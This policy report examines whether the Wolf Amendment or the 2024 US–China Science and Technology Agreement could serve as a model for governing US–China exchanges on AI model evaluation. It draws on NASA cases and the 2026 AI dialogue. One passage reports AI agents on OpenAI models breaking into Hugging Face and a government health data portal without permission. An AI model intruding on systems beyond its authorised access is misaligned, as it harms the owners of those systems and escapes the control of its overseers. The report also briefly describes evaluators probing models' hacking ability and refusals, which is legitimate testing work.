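# Banning or limiting US science contacts with China: the Wolf Amendment, the 2024 science agreement and AI evaluation

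## Two ways to limit science contacts, and why AI testing raises the choice

The United States limits its government's scientific contacts with China in two ways. The Wolf Amendment, a clause that Congress has included in NASA's annual spending law since April 2011, forbids the space agency and the White House science office to work bilaterally with China unless an exception applies. The US–China Science and Technology Agreement (STA), which the two governments signed in 1979 and last renewed on 13 December 2024, permits cooperation, but since the renewal only within a narrow field of basic research. Neither was written with the testing of advanced AI systems in mind, but in November 2026 the US Treasury secretary said he expected to discuss such testing with Beijing. If officials or their experts are to discuss it regularly, someone has to decide who may talk to whom and about what, and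 these two instruments are the closest existing models.

### The 2026 dialogue

In May 2026, around the time of President Trump's state visit to China, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, were cautious about the new consultation channels that came out of the visit. In September, Chinese and US teams discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. This put AI in the hands of trade negotiators. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the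 Taiwanese outlet UDN.

A few days later, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and formalized the arrangement. According to the Chinese version in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two sides agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House described the same two measures but called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use that term, Trump's preferred name for AI.

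The incident channel has attracted most of the attention, and the press has compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

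Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Agents running on OpenAI models had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo thought each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He also expected the work to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps inside existing AI safety institutions.

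An alert concerns something that has already gone wrong, whereas testing is meant to find the problem earlier. Bessent raised testing separately, in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the same sentence, he mentioned keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

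Bessent was describing what one side expected. He did not say which bodies would take part in the exchange, or whether "best practices" meant published methods or something closer to test results.

### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Neither government has announced any result on AI model testing.

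The details that emerged concerned military use. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* has the fullest account of the interview. There is only his word for the agreement, since no written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry was vaguer. It said that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control, but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz.

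There is even less on civilian safety. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted safety rules for AI and would work together on reasonable ones, according to The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*. When a journalist asked what minimal safety measures would consist of, Trump replied that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. An exchange on testing methods especially needs definitions, because two laboratories cannot compare how they test for "dangerous" behaviour until they agree on what counts as dangerous.

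The dialogue itself, as distinct from the leaders' meeting, may still take up testing. UDN reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and that their teams had been working, in person and online, on its agenda, participants and topics. That date comes from a single outlet and deserves some caution, and no result of such a session is public. It is also unclear which Chinese ministry is in charge. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, told the reporter to ask the "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

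Some commentators are meanwhile pressing for something close to what Bessent described. Five days after the leaders met, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Others expect little. VOA reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, suggested September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim for now was to discuss how each country sees the risks.

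### A spending ban and an executive agreement

The Wolf Amendment is named after Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that writes NASA's budget. It is an appropriations rider, a policy condition that Congress attaches to a spending law. Federal agencies can spend only the money Congress gives them, on the terms it sets. If the law bars spending on an activity, an agency cannot pay for the staff time, travel or contracts the activity would require, so the condition works as a ban. Congress does not need a separate statute on China to impose it. The drawback for supporters of the ban is that a rider lapses with the law that carries it, so Congress has to keep re-enacting the Wolf Amendment, as it has done so far.

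The Wolf Amendment is the best-known American example of a *categorical exclusion*, a rule that forbids contact with a named country on any subject without a specific exception. To get one, an agency must first certify to Congress that the activity meets certain conditions, chiefly that it carries no risk of passing sensitive technology or information to China.

The STA is an executive agreement, which the president's officials can conclude with another government without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. It sets out commitments between the two governments and gives their agencies common terms, such as who owns the results of joint work, under which they can write more detailed arrangements. It does not supply any money, and it cannot lift a spending ban that Congress has imposed, so it does not free NASA from the Wolf Amendment's limits. The amendment also binds the White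 House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), even though OSTP is the US executive agent for the STA, the office responsible for carrying the agreement out.

The renewed STA is a *scoped agreement*, meaning that it permits contact by default within listed subjects and conditions and does not cover the rest. In 2024 the negotiators limited it to basic research between the two governments, added protections, and left out "critical and emerging technologies", the US government's term for fields it considers important to national security. The term includes semiconductors, quantum computing and AI, and according to press reports of the renewal, AI is among the subjects left out.

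### What AI evaluation is, and who would meet

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's computers. She builds a practice network with known weaknesses, gives the model the tools a human intruder would use, and records how far it gets over many attempts. The model is also supposed to refuse such requests from the public, so she tests its safeguards by trying to get past the refusal. Her results depend heavily on details such as how many attempts she allowed and which tools she supplied, which is one reason testers in different countries might want to compare methods and results.

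The natural American participant is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it new duties, including making voluntary agreements with AI companies and testing their models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. CAISI must also assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and rated them behind American ones in performance and security. So the office that might compare methods with Chinese testers also examines Chinese models as a rival's products.

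China has no single government office that matches CAISI. The nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. Its Chinese name describes it more accurately as a research network, since the association represents its members abroad while the members do the technical work. Members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and a research academy under China's industry ministry. The state-backed Shanghai laboratory builds AI models as well as testing them, so an American evaluator meeting its staff could be talking to developers.

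An *AI evaluation contact* is an exchange between US and Chinese government bodies, or experts acting for them, about how they test advanced AI systems or what their tests found. The definition includes experts because most of the people in China who know how the tests work are in universities and laboratories. It excludes academics who meet at a conference on their own behalf and alerts that only report an incident. The material exchanged can range from published methods to results on unreleased models.

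Neither government has publicly named CAISI or the Chinese association as a participant in the dialogue. The Straits Times reported that on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent argued in the same CNBC interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Any contact on evaluation would have to take place alongside that policy.

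### Three questions for comparing restrictions

Any restriction on contact must specify whom it covers, which subjects it covers, and whether it forbids or allows contact by default. The table compares the Wolf Amendment and the 2024 science agreement on these points and includes what is publicly known about the 2026 dialogue.

| | Wolf Amendment | STA as renewed in 2024 | 2026 AI dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
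| **Whom does it cover?** | NASA and OSTP, in dealings with China or Chinese-owned companies | Agencies of the two governments | Bessent and He Lifeng chaired the September talks; full list of participants not public |
| **Which subjects?** | Any bilateral activity | Basic research, without critical and emerging technologies | Risks and benefits of AI; Bessent expects testing to be among them |
| **What is the default?** | Forbidden, unless an exception applies | Allowed, within the scope and conditions | No published rule |

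The Wolf Amendment binds only the bodies it names. Neither CAISI nor the Treasury is among them, so the amendment does not stop Bessent from holding his dialogue. Anyone who wants a Wolf-type rule for AI evaluation would have to ask Congress to write a new one.

The subject of a restriction is easy to define for space flight but much harder for AI, because a method for testing what a model can do may also help its developer improve it.

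The default determines who has to make the case. A CAISI engineer might want to ask colleagues in Shanghai how they set up their hacking tests. Under a categorical exclusion that covered CAISI, she couldn't ask until a senior official had certified to Congress that the conversation was safe, and an official who didn't want to sign could block it by doing nothing. Under a scoped agreement that listed testing methods, she could go ahead on the agreed conditions, and a colleague who objected would have to show that the conversation went beyond them. The outcome could therefore differ even if the facts and the risk were the same.

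The Wolf Amendment has exceptions, and NASA has used them. The renewed STA excludes AI work. This exclusion is weaker than a ban because it doesn't make every conversation about AI unlawful, but an agency that wanted to talk about testing would still have to find its authority outside the agreement. Copying the 2024 agreement word for word would therefore leave AI evaluation uncovered, while a ban modeled on the Wolf Amendment could allow some evaluation contacts if it had a usable exception.

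## What the Wolf Amendment forbids and what it lets through

The Wolf Amendment takes up less than a page of a spending law. The U.S. Congress enacted this version on 23 January 2026 as section 526 of Public Law 119-74. It bans bilateral work with China and the hosting of Chinese officials, allows an exception to both bans, and sets out a procedure for using the exception. The House spending bill for the following year, U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8845* (2026), repeats it word for word. How much contact the amendment prevents depends partly on this wording and partly on how nervously NASA and the universities it funds have read it.

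### The text, clause by clause

Under subsection (a), neither NASA nor OSTP may use funds from the act to "develop, design, plan, promulgate, implement, or execute" a bilateral policy, program, order or contract with China or a Chinese-owned company. Because the ban covers planning, a NASA manager who spends a paid afternoon drafting a joint project has already used federal money in a way it forbids, even if she never sends the draft to Beijing. The clause isn't limited to any particular technology, so a joint study of bird migration would need an exception just as a joint rocket engine would. The only exception in subsection (a) itself is for activities specifically authorized by a later law.

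The short list of agencies leaves out the National Space Council, the White House body that coordinates space policy. A NASA bill from Representative Brian Babin, in a January 2026 text from the House Science Committee (2026), would add the council. The bill would also put the ban in an authorization act, which sets an agency's programs rather than its annual budget. Even then, the restriction would apply only to money authorized in that act.

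The 2026 spending law also funds CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department. Section 532 requires Commerce to report to the appropriations committees every quarter on any official travel to China by its employees, including the purpose. If a CAISI engineer flew to Shanghai to discuss testing methods, Congress would learn of the trip only afterwards. Congress could extend the ban to CAISI staff by adding a few words to section 526.

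Subsection (b) forbids using the act's funds to host "official Chinese visitors" at facilities that NASA owns or uses. The clause doesn't mention Chinese students, tourists or scientists who come on their own account. It also doesn't define "official", so it is unclear whether the word covers the many Chinese scientists who work for state universities or laboratories.

The law doesn't define "China or any Chinese-owned company" either, but NASA does for its grants. Its grant manual, which Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates* summarizes, applies the phrase to the People's Republic of China, entities it owns, and entities incorporated under its law. Hong Kong and Macau count as China, but Taiwan does not. The phrase also covers Chinese universities, because NASA treats them as incorporated under Chinese law, according to the University of California's *Restrictions on Funding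 Activities with the People's Republic of China (PRC)* (2020), which cites a NASA circular of September 2012.

This definition depends on where an organization is registered and whether the Chinese state owns it. Read literally, it covers an American firm's subsidiary incorporated in Shanghai but not a Cayman Islands company owned by private Chinese investors. Babin's bill would write both tests into law. Among the members of the Chinese AI safety association, at least Tsinghua University would plainly count under NASA's definition.

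### How the exception entered the law

The original ban, section 1340 of the budget law of 15 April 2011 (Public Law 112-10), was stricter because it had no certification procedure. An agency that wanted to work with China had to persuade Congress to pass a law authorizing it. SpaceRef's *Office of Science and Technology Policy–Bilateral Activities with China* includes the ban's main clause. It is a copy of a decision by congressional auditors on whether OSTP had broken the ban in 2011.

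Congress relaxed the ban after seven months. *112th Congress Public Law 55*, of 18 November 2011, allowed NASA and OSTP to go ahead with an activity if they certified that it carried no risk of passing sensitive technology or information to China and told the appropriations committees at least 14 days beforehand. *113th Congress Public Law 6*, of 26 March 2013, made the exception harder to use by adding a condition about human rights, lengthening the notice to 30 days, and requiring the agency to supply the agenda. A later version added a role for the FBI.

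| | April 2011 | November 2011 | March 2013 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Section** | 1340 | 539 | 535 | 526 |
| **Exception** | Only a specific later law | Later law or certification | Later law or certification | Later law or certification |
| **What the agency certifies** | Nothing | No risk of sensitive transfer | The same, and no knowing dealings with officials tied to human-rights violations | As in 2013 |
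| **Notice** | None | 14 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| **Who receives it** | No one | Both appropriations committees | Both appropriations committees | Both committees and the FBI |
| **FBI consulted first?** | No | No | No | Yes |

The section number changes almost every time Congress re-enacts the rider, which makes its history tedious to trace. The wording of the main prohibition has barely changed since 2011, and almost all the revisions have been to the exception.

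### One request, step by step

Suppose a NASA scientist wants to hold a two-hour video call on 1 June with a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state body that runs many of China's research institutes. Each side has an instrument measuring dust around the Moon. The readings disagree, and she suspects that one instrument is badly calibrated.

She first has to work out whether the call is bilateral. If a German team had the same problem and joined, it probably wouldn't be, and she might not need certification. But only Americans and Chinese are on the call, and her salary comes from NASA's budget, so she should assume that the ban applies.

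NASA then consults the FBI. The law gives the FBI no formal veto and sets no deadline for its reply, so a slow reply could delay the call without anyone refusing it.

NASA must then certify two things. The first is that the call poses "no risk" of giving China, or a company it owns, any knowledge or technology that has implications for American national or economic security. The call's scientific value doesn't count, so an activity with a large benefit and a tiny risk fails. The standard can be met only because of the qualification about security implications. NASA can say that the calibration figures for a dust counter have none, even though the purpose of the call is to give them to the other side.

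NASA must also certify that the call won't involve "knowing interactions" with officials whom the United States has determined to be directly involved in human-rights violations. Because this condition covers only knowing interactions with officials already subject to such a finding, NASA doesn't have to investigate the past of every astronomer on the Chinese team.

The certification has to reach the House and Senate Appropriations Committees and the FBI by 2 May, 30 days before the call. The certification must describe the call's purpose, agenda, major participants, location and timing. The law lets NASA choose who signs it.

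NASA then waits. The amendment's text doesn't require the committees to approve anything, and if neither of them replies, the scientist can make her call on 1 June. Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment* nevertheless describes the exception as requiring prior approval from Congress, and people at NASA have used similar language. In practice, the members who receive the letter also write NASA's budget, so an administrator would be taking a risk by ignoring a sharp objection from them.

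To send Congress an agenda and a list of participants, someone at NASA has to plan the meeting, probably with the Chinese side, and planning is one of the acts subsection (a) forbids. Under a very strict reading, NASA would therefore need a certification before it could start preparing one. NASA evidently doesn't read the law that way, or it could never have used the exception.

A real example from 2015 went less smoothly. That September, NASA took part in a new civil space dialogue with China, led by the State Department. SpacePolicyOnline.com, a Washington news site, obtained NASA's letters to Congress under the Freedom of Information Act and reported on them in *Culberson Insists NASA Did Not Comply with Law Prior to China Meeting*. NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, signed the first letter on 31 July, well before the 28 September meeting in Beijing. It contained the certifications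 but little detail. The agency's chief financial officer sent a fuller letter on 16 September, only 12 days before the meeting. In it, he also disclosed that NASA would meet Chinese officials in Washington on 23 September, a week away.

John Culberson, the Texas Republican who had succeeded Wolf as chairman of the subcommittee, said that the notice was vague and that NASA had not complied. NASA replied that it had taken part in full accordance with the law, according to *Culberson Will "Vigorously Enforce" Restrictions on NASA-China Relationship*, from the same site. Culberson had a good point about the late details and the Washington meeting. His complaint that NASA had not disclosed the details of the discussions in Beijing was weaker, because the law requires a description of the planned activity beforehand but no report afterwards. The dispute also exposed gaps in the law, which doesn't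 specify how detailed an agenda must be or who decides whether a certification is good enough. In practice, compliance depended on whether the chairman was satisfied.

### What lies outside the ban

The biggest gap in the ban is multilateral work. The California Institute of Technology, which runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) for NASA, tells its staff in *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL* that work is generally multilateral, and so allowed, if it includes an institution from a third country or takes place under an international organization. Adding a second American university doesn't make the work multilateral, because it still involves only two countries.

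The results can look arbitrary. A Caltech employee may not write a paper with a colleague in Beijing as part of her official duties. She may if a colleague in Paris joins as a co-author, even though the Beijing colleague learns just as much. She may accept Chinese data from the shared archive of an international science team, but she may not make any agreement, written or oral, with a Chinese organization to get the same data directly.

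Caltech allows its researchers to travel to China on NASA money for an international workshop. While there, they may not discuss a bilateral project with the Chinese participants, and JPL staff may not give a talk at a Chinese university. Caltech can invite a speaker from a Chinese state laboratory to a conference that NASA partly funds, as long as the conference is multilateral and takes place away from NASA facilities and JPL. If the speaker then met with Caltech staff without anyone from a third country present, the meeting would be bilateral and therefore forbidden.

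The restriction also depends on affiliation, not citizenship, so a Chinese citizen who works at Caltech can work on a NASA project, while an American who holds a post at a Chinese university generally can't.

The amendment allows the use of anything already public. Chinese scientists can download NASA's published data, and NASA-funded scientists can use public data from Chinese ground stations to check their satellites' readings. A Caltech researcher can review a Chinese author's paper for a journal based outside China. She can also write to Chinese government bodies about an international working group, although the guidance suggests using the group's name and letterhead where possible.

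NASA's contractors may also buy commercial off-the-shelf goods from Chinese suppliers because, as Caltech explains, the buyer doesn't collaborate with the seller or give it specifications. A contractor can order a standard laboratory clamp from a catalogue, but working with the factory to design a better one would be development work, which falls under the ban. Lending equipment or materials to Chinese scientists also counts as collaboration.

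For AI testing, the most important gap in the Wolf Amendment is that it allows multilateral meetings. If Congress applied the same ban to CAISI, American and Chinese evaluators could still meet when testers from a third country, such as Singapore, took part, but they could not hold the same discussion on their own.

### How the ban reaches universities

Most people who have to follow the Wolf Amendment hold NASA grants rather than work for NASA or OSTP. NASA began adding the ban to its grant terms in a circular that took effect on 25 April 2011, ten days after the law did, according to UC Merced's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA)*. The condition binds the university that receives the grant and any partner to which it passes money. It applies even if no money goes to China, under what UTEP's *NASA Restrictions on Funding Activity with the People's Republic of China* calls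 a "no exchange of funds" arrangement.

The Wolf Amendment's grant condition applies to the work NASA funds, not to the whole university. A chemist with no NASA funding can work with Tsinghua University as far as the amendment is concerned. A professor who has both a NASA grant and a Chinese partner must keep the two projects separate. Otherwise, according to Northwestern University, NASA provides no further funds while the project it supports involves people affiliated with a Chinese entity.

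Universities differ in how they interpret the rules. Caltech says that a researcher with posts at both a Chinese and a European university can join a NASA proposal as a co-investigator under his European affiliation. Northwestern's guidance, which draws on the 2025 edition of NASA's grant manual, bars individuals affiliated with Chinese institutions from NASA-funded activities, so it could exclude the same researcher.

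Outside pressure favours the stricter reading. NASA's grant and technical officers review the participation of Chinese nationals before making an award, even though the law doesn't restrict them as individuals (UMBC, *NASA Restrictions on Funding Activities with China*). The University of California's summary warned of a stricter interpretation in recent federal prosecutions and advised applicants to disclose all their Chinese ties. In May 2026, a House committee reported on how well NASA enforces the ban (Ropes & Gray, *US House Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement*, 2026). A compliance officer who reads all this has little reason to approve a doubtful case, because refusing it loses the university one collaboration, perhaps one that nobody outside the department knew about.

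### Suspended geodesy and the Kepler conference

NASA's own staff have faced the same incentives. In 2011, NASA suspended work with China on space geodesy, which uses satellites and other space-based measurements to study the Earth's shape, rotation and gravity. The two sides had an agreement for this work dating from 1997 and had renewed it in 2010. In autumn 2013, Bolden told an audience at Gettysburg College that the work would resume and that he had decided this in discussion with Wolf.

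This account of the geodesy work comes from *Wolf Usurps NASA Authority on International Cooperation* (2013) by Gregory Kulacki, a critic of the ban who worked on China for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. NASA's spokesman, Allard Beutel, described a narrower restart in Physics Today's *Ban on US–China space-program ties means missed opportunities for NASA* (2013). He said that Bolden had met the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing to discuss only one topic, resuming a suspended arrangement to coordinate Earth-observation data on the Himalayas through an organization in Nepal. He also said that Bolden had given Congress the required 30 days' notice and the certifications. In both accounts, NASA suspended work because of the amendment and restarted some of it in 2013. The accounts differ on what the work was, and the Himalayan project is better documented.

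By 2013 the law allowed certified activities, including bilateral ones, so Kulacki went too far in arguing that Wolf was breaking his own law by agreeing to the resumption. His stronger objection was that a NASA official could not tell what the law permitted without asking Wolf personally. Bolden complained that the law put NASA in "a pretty tight box" and was more restrictive than Congress realized.

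Around the same time, NASA turned away people whom the law did not exclude. Its Ames Research Center in California was to host a conference in November 2013 on planets around other stars, which NASA's Kepler telescope studied. The organizers told six Chinese scientists that they could not attend. Two prominent American scientists said they would boycott the meeting. Wolf then publicly told Bolden that the amendment did not apply to Chinese individuals who weren't representing their government, and NASA invited the six to reapply.

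The Kepler organizers had confused the amendment with a NASA moratorium that they wrongly thought was still in force. Earlier that year, police had arrested a Chinese contractor from another NASA centre as he tried to leave the country. His computer turned out to hold no sensitive information, but Bolden, at Wolf's urging, stopped issuing new credentials to people from China and several other countries while NASA reviewed its background checks. Physics Today quoted Beutel as saying the organizers had acted out of "extreme caution". Bolden blamed middle managers and the government shutdown that October.

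Their caution is understandable, because Wolf had severely criticized the leaders of Ames that year over a course that young Chinese engineers had attended there in 2009. A manager who remembered this would not have expected Wolf to ask her to let Chinese visitors in.

The amendment accounts for only some of what NASA has avoided. It forbids NASA to make agreements with Chinese institutes or host Chinese officials without a certification. It did not require NASA to exclude the Kepler scientists. Nor did it keep China out of the International Space Station, although people sometimes blame it for that. According to Physics Today, the United States had rebuffed China's attempt to join about a decade before 2013, well before the amendment existed. Kulacki told the magazine that scientists were avoiding uncontroversial projects because they were unclear about what the ban meant. No one can count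 projects that were never proposed, but the Kepler episode makes his claim believable.

### Two Moon missions

NASA later used the exception with more confidence. In January 2019, China's Chang'e-4 became the first spacecraft to land on the far side of the Moon. NASA said that month that it had discussed with China whether NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter could detect the plume of dust from the landing. Knowing how far such dust travels would help future landers. The orbiter could not be in the best position when Chang'e-4 landed, but it photographed the site some weeks later.

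Thomas Zurbuchen, then NASA's head of science, said the discussions had the required approval from Congress. NASA added that its data would be public and that the two agencies would present any significant findings at a United Nations meeting in Vienna. This made it fairly easy to argue that there was "no risk", because China would receive only what everyone else could also have.

Chang'e-5 brought back lunar soil in December 2020, and China later invited foreign scientists to apply to borrow some. A NASA-funded geologist who borrowed a sample would have to make an agreement directly with a Chinese government agency, which the ban forbids. In late 2023, NASA told researchers that it had certified the matter to Congress, so those it funded could apply. The permission covered only the Chang'e-5 samples. In April 2025, China named Brown University and Stony Brook University among seven institutions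 in six countries that would receive samples.

The exception seems to be written for a single event, with a place, a time and a list of participants. But for the samples, NASA certified a type of activity before anyone knew which scientists would take part. That suggests the exception can cover a continuing arrangement, if Congress doesn't object.

### Collision warnings at Mars and in Earth orbit

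The closest precedents for talking to China about AI safety are NASA's exchanges with China to keep spacecraft from colliding. In February 2021, China's Tianwen-1 went into orbit around Mars, where American, European, Indian and Emirati spacecraft were already circling. Each operator can predict its own craft's path, but needs the other operators' predictions to tell whether a collision is possible. In March, NASA's acting administrator, Steve Jurczyk, said that China had given NASA Tianwen-1's orbital data so that NASA could check for close approaches. NASA confirmed in a statement that it was exchanging limited information with the other four agencies to protect their missions.

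It helped that the useful information was modest. A table of predicted positions shows where a spacecraft will be but reveals very little about how its engine works or what its cameras can see. A flight to Mars takes months, and everyone knew roughly when Tianwen-1 would arrive, so NASA could have given 30 days' notice without putting anything in danger. It could perhaps also have argued that an arrangement among five space agencies was multilateral and needed no notice.

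The amendment has not stopped NASA and China's space agency from contacting each other about possible satellite collisions. At a space congress in Sydney in October 2025, Alvin Drew, NASA's director for space sustainability, said that the Chinese agency had just initiated such contact for the first time, proposing to move its satellite while NASA's stayed where it was. Drew said that NASA had for years sent similar messages to China, offering to move its own satellite. Payload wrote in 2025 that the amendment had "completely stalled" any talks of cooperation between the two agencies. That may well be true of joint missions, but it is wrong about collision warnings.

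These messages do not fit the procedure easily. Small errors in predicting an orbit grow with time, so operators usually learn of a dangerous approach only days in advance, too late for NASA to certify the contact 30 days beforehand. Yet if two agencies agree which satellite will move, they are coordinating bilaterally in the ordinary sense of the words.

There are at least two ways to make the practice lawful. One is to argue that a single warning isn't a "policy, program, order, or contract" and so falls outside subsection (a). That argument works for an isolated email but is harder to maintain once the emails become routine, with agreed contacts and an agreed format. Another is to certify the whole practice in advance, as NASA did for the Chang'e-5 samples. The certification could describe the kind of message, the data it would contain and the offices that would exchange it, without giving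 dates for near misses that nobody has predicted yet.

Applying the Wolf Amendment's rules to AI testers would create the same difficulty. If CAISI found during a test that a widely used Chinese model would help people break into hospital networks, it would want to tell the developer that week. Waiting 30 days would leave the hospitals exposed. CAISI would also have to certify that explaining the flaw carried no risk of revealing anything sensitive, which would be much harder than certifying the same about a satellite's position.

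## What the 2024 renewal removed, added and kept

The December 2024 renewal of the Science and Technology Agreement kept much of the 1979 wording, but it dropped universities and added terms on researcher safety and data exchange. Press reports say that it also excludes AI, but it is much less clear that the agreement's text does.

### An umbrella for agency agreements

The STA is an umbrella for more specific agreements between agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), about 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements accompany it, in fields from agriculture and health to nuclear safety. These fields include standards and metrology, the science of measurement, which is probably the closest existing field to AI testing. Science agreements like the STA are common, and the United States has 60 of them, with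 partners including Japan, Brazil and the European Union.

In a 2010 memorandum, the US Environmental Protection Agency and China's environment ministry agreed to cooperate "in accordance with and subject to" the STA (EPA, 2014). Agency agreements of this kind follow the STA's general rules unless the two sides agree otherwise.

Suppose seismologists at an American and a Chinese government agency want to pool their earthquake sensor readings. Their agencies would sign a protocol, or add to an existing one, naming the project and dividing the costs. The STA's rules on inventions, visits and access to sites would apply. A Joint Commission of officials from both countries, which ordinarily meets once a year, would follow this and all the other projects.

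This structure doesn't require anyone to start a project. If no agency proposed one, both governments could comply with the STA for five years without doing any joint science.

OSTP leads the American side of the Joint Commission, where its director usually meets China's science minister every two years. These meetings are bilateral, so under the Wolf Amendment OSTP would need a certification before spending any of the funds the amendment covers on one.

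### A lapse and a backdated renewal

President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the STA on 31 January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. It ran for five years at a time, and the two governments kept extending it.

Extending the agreement in 2018 took three protocols. The first, signed in January (US Department of State, *Scientific and Technological Cooperation*, 2018), and the second, signed in June (US Department of State, *Protocol between the United States of America and China extending the Agreement*, 2018), only extended the agreement. It then ended on 26 August. The third protocol, which dates from September and was published under the same title as the January one, revived the agreement with effect from 27 August and added a new annex on intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service dates the 2018 amendments to June,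 but the signed text shows that they came with the September protocol.

Something similar happened at the next renewal, only more slowly. The five-year term ran out in August 2023, and the governments signed a short extension on 31 August, four days late, according to the library record for *Scientific and technical cooperation* (2023). They added another six months in February 2024, as the South China Morning Post reported. The STA then lapsed on 27 August 2024. (An article by the American Institute of Physics, McKenzie (2024), in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*, puts the lapse in 2023, before the short extensions.)

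Officials signed the current protocol in Beijing on 13 December 2024, despite Republican objections. It extends the STA for five years from 27 August 2024, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024). Because the extension was backdated, there was formally no gap, and the agreement runs until August 2029.

The gap of three and a half months could have ended some of the agencies' own agreements under the STA. The 1979 text, reproduced in the USC U.S.-China Institute's *U.S.-China Agreement on Scientific and Technological Exchange, Jan. 31, 1979*, provides that ending the STA does not affect agreements already made under it. But the September 2018 protocol refers to some agreements that are "coterminous" with the STA, meaning that they expire when it does. In the autumn of 2024, an agency would have had to check the terms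 of its own agreement to know whether it was still in force.

### The terms side by side

The State Department published the renewed text in April 2025, and two commentaries examine it in some detail. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, by Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is broadly favourable. Mark Cohen, a specialist in Chinese intellectual property law, is more critical on his blog, China IPR. The table draws on both commentaries and the State Department's announcements to compare the renewal with the 1979 agreement and the 2018 annex.

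| | Before the renewal | Since December 2024 | How firm is the current term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | Agencies, universities and other organizations | The two governments | Limits the scope |
| **Subjects** | A broad list, open to additions by agreement | Basic research in the hard sciences | Limits the scope |
| **Entry, exit and access to places and data** | "Best efforts" | "Best efforts", in almost the same words | A duty to try |
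| **Detention and exit bans** | No term in 1979 | Neither side "should" use them against participants | An expectation |
| **Government data** | Only the general term on access | An annex on transparency and reciprocity | A mechanism that agencies may choose to use |
| **Inventions** | Detailed rules in the 2018 annex | Rules that build on the 2018 annex | Mostly "shall" |
| **Review inside the US government** | No term in 1979 | Agencies clear projects in advance | An American procedure |

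In an international agreement, "shall" normally creates a legal duty, while "should" expresses what the parties hope or expect. The new promise on detention sounds the strictest of the additions, but it is written with "should."

### Universities left outside

In 1979 the two governments promised to "encourage and facilitate" contacts among government agencies, universities and other institutions. The fields included agriculture, energy, space, health, engineering and "educational and scholarly exchange", and the governments could add others. According to CSIS, people understood this to include the social sciences and humanities.

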